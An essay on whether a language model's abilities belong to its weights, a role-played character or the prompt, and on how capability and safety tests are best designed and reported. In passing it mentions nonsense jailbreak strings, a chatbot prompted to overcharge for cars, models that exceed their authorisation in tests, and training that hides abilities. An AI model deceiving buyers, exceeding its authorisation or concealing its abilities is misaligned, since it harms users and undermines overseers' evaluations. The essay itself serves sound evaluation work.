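Unlike chat training, a role prompt doesn't change the network's weights. If the same network solves the ball problem when prompted to play a physicist but gets it wrong when prompted to play a seven-year-old, does the ability to solve it belong to the network, the character or both together?

A capability could belong to the network, the character, or the network and the prompt together. Or the answer may depend on why we want to know. A company checking its model for dangerous knowledge and a teacher looking for a realistic simulated pupil may be asking about different things.

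### Abilities that don't show

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A good baseball player who is asleep on a plane has the general ability to hit a home run but not the specific ability to hit one then. A bad player lacks both, even with a bat in hand. If abilities belong to the network, a model playing a child is like the sleeping player, in that it keeps its general abilities but lacks some specific ones while it plays the role.

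The child role may also be what philosophers call a mask, something that keeps a disposition from showing without removing it. A wine glass in thick bubble wrap won't break if it falls, but it is still fragile because the wrapping doesn't change the glass. A role prompt similarly leaves the network unchanged, whereas further training changes it, much as heat treatment toughens glass.

This comparison doesn't tell us which abilities a network has in the first place. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have proposed a definition. They start from an old idea about people, that you can do something if you would succeed if you tried. Since a network may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, they ask what best explains its output. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, the following holds reliably across questions:

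*if aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, then the output succeeds.*

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture (the layout of its calculations). They treat everything else, including the prompt and the method of picking tokens, as conditions under which the model runs. So if the model reliably solved physics problems in just one role, that would be enough to show that the network can solve them, however badly it does when playing a child.

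The clause about aiming rules out accidental success. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is right, but the model hasn't added the numbers. Changing the question is a way to check whether a model is adding. If it is, it will answer 58 when the user asks for 24 + 34, and still answer 57 when the user writes "23 plus 34".

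For the ball problem, we could move the ball to the Moon, where its acceleration would be about 1.6 metres per second squared, or change the thrower's name. A model that is doing physics should change its answer on the Moon and ignore the name. A model playing a child might say "zero" in both places, then say "upwards" if asked about the ball on its way up. The best explanation of those answers is that the model is producing what a child would say.

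Harding and Sharadin would count only the answers in which the model attempts the problem. Suppose a model in the role of a child answers 100 physics questions. In 70 cases it says what a child would say, and is always wrong. In the other 30 it attempts the physics and gets 27 right. It scores 27% on all 100 questions, but 90% on the 30 it attempts.

Testers could abuse this method by dismissing every wrong answer as not a real attempt. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to decide in advance what counts as an attempt. They also warn against relying on attempts that cover only a narrow range of questions. The 30 attempts in this example might all have been at easy problems.

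Harding and Sharadin also discuss a harder case, in which developers train a model so thoroughly that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that training has removed the ability. Similarly, a person might dance well if they tried, yet be too nervous ever to try. One solution is to count only what is practically available to the person, and Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring this for a language model by how probable the output is. That probability depends on the prompt, so even a definition that assigns the ability to the network has to refer to the text the network receives.

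### Doctors in novels

The best argument for attributing abilities to characters is that a reader needs to know what a character knows to predict what that character will do. A doctor in a novel can recognise a heart attack that a bus driver mistakes for indigestion, although one author wrote both. The author's knowledge of medicine doesn't explain the driver's mistake. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the characters in a network's text, but risky to attribute them to the network itself.

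Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play supports the same view. *Mask or Mind* (Berger and Dung, 2026) illustrates the account with Hamlet, who kills Polonius because he mistakes him for Claudius, although the actor playing Hamlet does not believe that Polonius is Claudius. A human actor has beliefs and goals offstage, whereas Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as "role play all the way down". Berger and Dung take this to mean that the network has no beliefs of its own, but they note that Shanahan has since suggested a more modest reading, in which role play is mainly a useful way to describe chatbots.

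Berger and Dung point out that a description can be useful without matching the mechanism. "The physicist can solve this problem" may predict the model's answers well even if nothing inside the network corresponds to a physicist. Marks and colleagues consider a range of views about where a chatbot's goals come from. At one extreme, the network is like an actor with goals of its own, and at the other it is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. Abilities may have a different source from goals, so the network could be doing all the arithmetic even if all the goals belong to the character.

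Marks and colleagues also use fiction to explain where mistakes come from. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too, or may have chosen the number as part of a coded message that has nothing to do with the character. When a chat model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the mistake probably comes from the network, which corresponds to the author, because the network itself lacks the correct count. A wrong answer from a simulated child is more likely to come from the character.

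If the speaker is a chemistry professor and the author believes the false boiling point, it is unclear which of them lacks the knowledge. The professor ought to know the correct figure, but the story doesn't contain one. One can reply that a character knows only what the text shows, so this professor is a bad chemist. That view is consistent, but it means we can't learn what a character knows from its description and have to see what the author is able to write.

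Some failures aren't caused by missing knowledge in either the character or its author, the network. Researchers have found strings of apparent nonsense that get chat models to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues doubt that the network takes such a string as a sign that the assistant is more willing to help. They compare it to changing a character's behaviour by getting the author drunk. The string changes the output without describing anybody, so a prompt can't always work by changing the character.

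### The conversation as the speaker

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that a chatbot user is talking to a thread, a series of runs in which each run receives the conversation so far. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, reviews the other candidates Chalmers considers. The model itself, as a set of weights, is only a list of numbers until a machine runs it. A particular machine doesn't fit either, because one machine handles many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. We could treat all the machines that run the model for us as one virtual machine, but a service can also switch models during a conversation without seeming to replace the speaker.

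A thread is an odd object because it may be spread over several machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which has no single machine of its own but is real enough for customers to put things in it and find them there later.

Chalmers says that a thread can have quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if we can reasonably interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it really has the belief. By this standard, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

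Chalmers writes about speakers, but his idea also applies to abilities. If we give the ball problem to a physicist persona and a child persona in separate conversations, the two are separate threads. The physicist quasi-believes that the ball is still accelerating at the top, and the child quasi-believes that it isn't. If both quasi-beliefs belonged to the network, the network would have contradictory quasi-beliefs.

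However, a user can change the role mid-conversation. Congdon objects that telling a model to act as a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs, even though the thread continues. A thread could likewise solve the ball problem as a physicist and fail to solve it as a child one message later. Congdon prefers a much smaller unit, the text so far together with the weights that produce the next token. Congdon hasn't tried having two models take turns supplying tokens, but expects that they could still write a coherent reply.

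Congdon's unit usefully changes as soon as the role does, but a single token is too small because solving a problem often takes many. A better unit is the whole run that produces an answer, made up of the weights, the starting text and the rules for picking tokens and stopping. On this view, "this model can solve the ball problem" is incomplete until we specify the starting text and the rules.

If abilities belong to each combination of network and prompt, then far too many things have abilities. Adding a full stop to the prompt would create a new combination, and test results from the old one would strictly be no evidence about the new one. In practice, we expect a model that solves a problem under one prompt to solve it under most similar prompts, because the weights are the same. It is therefore natural to say that the ability is in the weights.

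### Swapping roles and networks

We can test these views by changing the role while keeping the network, and then changing the network while keeping the role. Senthil Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic test includes both kinds of swap. The last column compares the odds of a right answer in the two roles:

| Network | Weak student | Strong student | Odds as strong student ÷ odds as weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
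| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 78.0% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 94.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 78.7% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 97.7% | 14.9 |

The larger Llama did better than the smaller one in both roles, and every network did better as the strong student, so the score depends on both the network and the role.

How much of the score is due to the network and how much to the role depends on how we measure it. In percentage points, the change of role made about twice as much difference to the smaller Llama (32 points) as to the larger one (15). In odds, it made the same difference to both. With only 100 questions, this match may be luck, and the other two networks have quite different odds ratios. There seems to be no fixed amount that a role adds to the score, and no fixed share of the score that is due to it.

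Someone who gives abilities to the network can reply that all these numbers are performances. The network's capability is the best it can reliably do under any role:

capability(*W*) = the highest value of accuracy(*W*, *r*) over all permitted prompts *r*

Here *W* stands for the weights. The weak student's score then makes no difference. This is a good reply, but it relies on the word "permitted". Harding and Sharadin's clause about aiming excludes a prompt that simply contains the answers. It is less clear whether to permit a prompt of 500 artificial tokens found by computer search, like those in the chess experiments, because it might bring out a skill the network already has or teach it a new one. The choice of permitted prompts therefore partly determines what the network can do.

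Someone who thinks abilities belong to characters can say that the two Llamas play different strong students, just as two novelists can write different Napoleons, one a much better general than the other. That seems right, but it means that "the strong student" identifies a particular character only once we name the network.

### The genius and the pianist

Naming a genius in the prompt can't make a model do more than its network can compute. Similarly, a novelist can write that the heroine factored a 300-digit number in her head, but can't print the factors if nobody has found them.

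This is a serious objection to the idea that characters have abilities of their own, but it has limits. A novelist can spend a week on a witty reply that a character gives in a second, so novelists can write characters quicker than themselves. A network can also surpass the people who produced its training data, as chess networks showed by outplaying every player in theirs. And nobody can determine everything a network can do by inspecting its weights, so sometimes the only way to find out that it can solve a problem is to find a character who solves it.

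Playing a character can also involve actually doing what the character does. An actor can play a surgeon convincingly without being able to remove an appendix, but a pianist who plays a concert pianist in a film, on a real piano, really performs the music. Solving exam physics problems is like playing the piano in this respect. If a network playing a physicist works through an unfamiliar problem and reaches the right answer, it has solved the problem, even though it was playing a character.

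Other tasks, like surgery, require more than writing the right answer. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses an online debate in which Chalmers said that Claude doesn't role-play the assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, who helped propose the persona selection model, asked whether a model that continues a transcript as John F. Kennedy would then be realising Kennedy. The essay answers that the two roles differ in how well they fit the facts. The real Kennedy could sign a cheque or telephone Jacqueline, and a character on a language model can't. A model playing the assistant really has users and often software tools. This difference hardly matters for the ball problem, because either character can pick C.

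If a pianist plays a character in a film, the pianist's skill exists before the film and remains after it. The playing gets no better if the script calls the character the greatest pianist alive. The network corresponds to the pianist, which favours attributing the capability to the network. However, an actor who had learned the finger movements for one piece could pass for a pianist until someone asked for another. A model that has memorised test answers can likewise seem to have an ability it lacks, so the test has to use unfamiliar problems.

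### What the child role leaves in place

A network that plays a child still has the weights that let it play an adult. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* points out that a model playing Kennedy understands nearly all common human and programming languages, which Kennedy did not. If abilities belonged entirely to characters, this knowledge would have to disappear when the model started playing Kennedy and return when it stopped.

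Still, knowledge in the weights may play no part in a particular answer. Berger and Dung recount an example from Shanahan and colleagues in which a malicious prompt tells a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, and the weights contain the cars' true values. Suppose the same model also plays a second seller, who doesn't know what the cars are worth and overcharges by mistake. We could tell the two sellers apart by varying details that affect a car's value, such as a known fault in one model of gearbox. The dishonest seller's price should rise and fall with the true value but stay somewhat above it. The ignorant seller's price should stay the same if only an expert would know about the detail.

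If the price follows the true value, the network is using that value while the character conceals it. Otherwise, the network may have computed the value without using it, or may never have computed it. Harding and Sharadin accept that a behavioural test can't distinguish between processes that always give the same output, and that researchers may have to look inside the network, as they did with the chess network set to play like a beginner.

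Withholding can be explained without attributing the knowledge to the network. Perhaps a chat model asked to play a child is an assistant playing a child, and the assistant is the character who knows the physics. Marks and colleagues consider such layered roles, and there is some evidence for them. When Lu and colleagues gave a Llama model the role of an engineer and asked if it was a language model, its answer was that it was both. When they steered it away from the assistant character, it answered that it was not a language model.

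*Many Are My Names* (2026) looked for features linked to the assistant in a network playing four other characters. It found many of them in all four, including some for the assistant's habits and identity. Strengthening certain features in one layer could make the model stop the requested role play or story and comment on it as the assistant. So the assistant doesn't seem to vanish when a chat model takes on a role. But these features concern the assistant's manner and identity, so they don't show whether its knowledge of physics stays active, and four characters in one model are a small sample.

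A base model has no default assistant, so an always-present assistant can't explain its capabilities, even if it can explain a chat model's. A base model that continues a child's homework with a wrong answer can still continue a textbook with the right one. Unless some knowledgeable character is present behind both texts, they have only the network in common.

### Working on paper

In all the cases so far, a role could be choosing which of the network's abilities we see. Written working is different because it adds computation. To multiply 347 by 28, a model can write 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, then add them to get 9,716. If a problem needs *D* steps in a fixed order, and the network can do at most *d* of them for each token it produces, then:

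minimum number of tokens = *D* / *d*

If the network can do 20 steps per token, a problem with 60 steps needs at least three tokens. If the model must answer in a single token, it can't work the problem out in any role.

A role that leads the model to write out its steps can therefore change what it solves, as Kong and colleagues' teacher role did on the last-letters test. When GPT-3.5 had no role and gave a wrong answer straight away, it had not already worked out the right one.

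Harding and Sharadin's distinction between attempting a task and succeeding at it helps here. If we ignore lucky guesses:

score = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The child in the earlier example scored 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. Replacing the child with a physicist would raise the share of questions that the model attempts. According to Harding and Sharadin, written working makes a model's attempts at a task more likely to succeed but doesn't affect whether it attempts the task. A role prompt can increase either the number of attempts or their success rate, so "the role brought out a hidden ability" is only one possible explanation of a higher score.

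One can still say that the ability belongs to the network, rather than to the network and the prompt together, provided we add that the network needs room to write out its working. We usually say that someone who can do long multiplication only on paper can do long multiplication, because the person does every step. A calculator would be different, since it does some of the arithmetic itself. A model's written working is like the work on paper, because the same weights do every step.

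There is less reason to attribute the capability to the character. The prompt "Let's think step by step" includes no character, yet it beat the role prompt on two of the three tests where Kong and colleagues' roles helped most. If an instruction without a character can produce the same gain, the gain doesn't require one.

### Why we want to know

Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and would draw it wherever is most useful for testing. They suggest treating anything that testers hold fixed in every test as part of the model. If a school always runs a chatbot with the prompt "You are a physics tutor", its pupils use the network together with that prompt, so the network's scores under other roles don't matter to them.

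They also allow for abilities that exist only in a particular setting. In their example, someone can pick out the forgeries in a set of Ming vases only because they have already seen every vase and been told which are fake. This person can't detect forgeries in general, but could do the job at an auction house that sells only those vases. A model that has memorised a set of exam questions may likewise do well on that exam but badly on the next one.

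For someone worried about misuse, the general ability matters more. Harding and Sharadin imagine a chatbot with a perfect filter that blocks every harmful reply. The filtered chatbot can't produce such a reply, but the network inside it still can, just as a glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile. Anyone who obtained the weights could run them without the filter, so a safety test of the filtered chatbot wouldn't show what they could make the network do.

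A teacher who wants to practise on a simulated pupil cares about what the character can do. If the pupil is supposed to be unable to subtract with borrowing, it has to keep making the mistake, even though the network can subtract correctly. "This pupil can't subtract" is then true in the same way as "Hamlet can't make up his mind", as a statement about a fictional character.

Our purposes determine which question we are asking about a capability, but not its answer. A car has different top speeds on a racetrack and an icy road, but once we specify which one we mean, the answer depends on the car. So a company can't justify calling its model harmless just by choosing a convenient purpose. It can report how its chatbot behaves with the filter on, but that doesn't answer a question about the weights.

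The hardest disagreements are between people who have the same purpose. Two testers may both want to know whether a network could help someone make a weapon. After a thousand failed prompts, one finds a role that gets it to help. The other thinks no real user would ever have found that role. They agree about the weights and every score, but disagree about whether to count that role when judging what the network can do.

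## Which roles should a capability test use, and what should its report say?

The two testers might disagree less if each stated their exact claim. One may mean that the model can help make a weapon under the right prompt, and the other that a typical user will never get such help. Both claims can be true. A third possible claim is that the model cannot help at all. Each claim needs a different test, and finding any role that worked would disprove the third.

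### What the model can do at best

To show that a model can solve school physics problems, a tester needs only one permitted prompt under which the model solves them reliably. The tester should try no role, a plain expert role and a line that names only the topic, each in two or three wordings. With a chat model, the tester should probably spend any remaining effort on the answer format and the amount of written working, which have often changed scores more than an expert role has. With a base model, the tester should pay more attention to signs in the prompt of a skilled author.

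Testers should then try the highest-scoring prompt on new questions, because the best of many scores is partly luck. If the model gets several tries at each question, the report should give the number of tries.

In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of use, and capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Maximum effort is sensible for a best-case claim, but "upper bound" is the wrong term because another prompt or setting might raise the score.

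### What a typical user will get

A claim about typical use requires the prompts that people actually write. Most of the test should use the default assistant with the product's normal settings and safeguards, and one try per question. Expert roles should appear about as often as users write them. If a share *w* of users write each kind of prompt, then:

typical score = Σ *w* × accuracy with that kind of prompt

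Suppose 80% of users name no role and get 80% accuracy, 15% name an expert and get 81%, and 5% use an unusual character and get 60%. The typical score, averaged over all users, is about 79%. Readers can't see the unusual character's 60% from that average, so the report should give it separately.

The number of wordings can matter more than the number of questions. If testers draw *m* wordings at random from those that users write, and collect *N* answers divided equally among them, then:

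typical error ≈ √(σ²/*m* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

Here *p* is the average accuracy and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings. Suppose *p* is 80% and σ is 4 points. With one wording and 10,000 questions, the typical error is about 4 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. With 16 wordings and 625 questions each, which is the same 10,000 answers in total, the error falls to about 1.1 points.

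A model's best results can be much better than its typical ones. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at extremely hard problems, bad at working out what the user wants, and highly useful to people who know how to bring out its intelligence. This is a reviewer's judgment rather than a measurement, but if it is right, a test with carefully built prompts would overstate the results most people get.

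### What the model cannot do

One success can establish that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can strictly establish that it lacks one. Suppose a fraction *q* of all prompts would bring out the ability, and a tester draws *n* prompts at random. The chance of missing it every time is:

P(miss) = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If one prompt in a hundred works, 100 randomly chosen prompts will all fail about 37% of the time, and 300 about 5% of the time. Real tests are weaker than this because a tester's prompts tend to resemble one another and so fail together. People who want to misuse a model keep changing the prompt until something works, rather than choosing prompts at random, and then share it.

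The same arithmetic applies to a score of zero. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 release announcement for the model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The sentence reporting these results doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 100, a true rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with the result. The test also measures what Astra does rather than what it can do, so a zero is no evidence that it lacks the ability.

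A test of inability should therefore use every prompt that a best-case test would use, along with stronger methods such as adding tools, allowing many more tries, training the model on some examples of the task, or looking for the answer in its activations. Failures in the role of a seven-year-old or a weak student are not evidence of inability, since a model playing those roles is supposed to fail. Developers can train a model to show an ability only under certain prompts, so even a wide search may miss it.

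It helps to decide in advance which prompts count. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out what would put a model in its "Critical" category for hacking. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal", so a prompt that supplied the plan would not count. OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, which makes sense because experts may notice that a failed attempt was nearly right.

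Even after such a search, "the model cannot do this" is too strong a conclusion. A tester can more safely write that 300 prompts, tried ten times each, and a week of work by two experts produced no success. Readers can then judge whether someone with more time might do better.

### When the model refuses

Refusals make it especially hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A chat model that declines a question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with requests the released version would refuse.

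The helpful-only version has different weights from the released network, so its score isn't strictly the released network's score. But the training that removes refusals need not teach the model any biology or programming. If the helpful-only version can answer a question, the released network probably contains most of what is needed to answer it. A failure by the helpful-only version is better evidence of inability than a refusal, though how strong that evidence is depends on how hard the testers tried to get a correct answer.

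A developer should rate a model's danger before giving credit for its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards adapted to each model's capabilities. If OpenAI had rated the models only with safeguards in place, better safeguards would have made them look less capable. The card also reports that none of the models reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That is a claim about what the models can't do, so it needs a wider search than the high ratings do.

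### One model with two names

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Anthropic had introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 dropped the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity.

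Suppose testers want to know whether Fable 5.2 can help someone break into a computer system. If they are asking what the underlying model can do, they should use Mythos, or a version with even fewer restrictions, because Fable could fail even if the underlying model has the ability. But a success by Mythos wouldn't show that the public can use that ability, so testers should use Fable with its safeguards on to find out what a member of the public will get.

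Safeguards can also affect harmless questions. After Fable 5's release, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards in a way that "substantially reduces false positives", meaning legitimate requests that the safeguards block, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Suppose a model without safeguards gets 90% of 100 ordinary biology questions right. If safeguards block 20 of them and the model gets 90% of the other 80 right, it scores 72%. If an update reduces the number blocked to ten, the score rises to 81%. Students who use the model for homework then get more correct answers, even though it has learned no biology.

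### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

Neither setup depends on an expert role. They differ in the harness, the software that passes text between the model and the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

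ARC Prize published more detail about the original GPT-6 Astra in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are its scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

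At low effort, the two setups' scores differed by about 80 points. In the standard setup, more effort usually helped, though low effort did worse than none. In the adapted setup, effort made almost no difference. Someone who tested only the standard setup at maximum effort might have mistaken 62.7% for the limit of what Astra could do, although it scored much higher in the adapted setup.

OpenAI had complained about this problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it showed a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own settings, so the leaderboard had understated what at least one of these models could do.

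OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. Both have a point, because a standard setup is better for comparing models under the same conditions, and one adapted to the model is better for finding out the most it can do. But the same conditions may suit one model better than another, just as one role prompt may. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups.

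The choice of setup can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming the setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The adapted setup mostly lets the model keep using its own reasoning, so the higher score belongs to the model in much the same way as a gain from written working. ARC Prize also tried a third setup that let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs. For a maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to predict how the guards would move. Astra deserves credit for writing the programs, but a separate computer ran them, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

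### Writing the result in one sentence

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the company for relying on this number when the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. A more informative sentence would be: "At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and its best score in the standard setup was 62.7%." Adding the exact prompt and the number of tries would make it more informative still.

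A report that compares a model with people should also describe the human baseline precisely. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, but the baseline for each level is the median among only those who completed it. "Better than the median person who finished" is therefore more accurate than "better than the average person".

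For a test of role prompts, a vague report might be: "Expert prompting gives 78% accuracy in physics." Here is a better version, with invented numbers:

"Model X (November 2026 version) answered 78% of 500 new four-option questions correctly with the system prompt 'You are an expert in physics', and 77% with no role. It wrote out its working and had one try at each question."

The vague sentence makes the role sound useful, but the longer one shows that the role may have added only one percentage point, which is five more correct answers out of 500. The longer sentence also gives other testers most of what they need to repeat the experiment. An appendix can supply the full prompt, the sampling settings and the scoring program.

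To judge whether those five answers could be luck, a reader also needs to know how many answers changed. Suppose the role corrected 20 answers and spoiled 15. If each of these 35 changes was equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two numbers would have a standard deviation of √35, or about 5.9, so a difference of five could easily be luck. If the role had corrected five answers and spoiled none, chance would produce a result that good only about 3% of the time.
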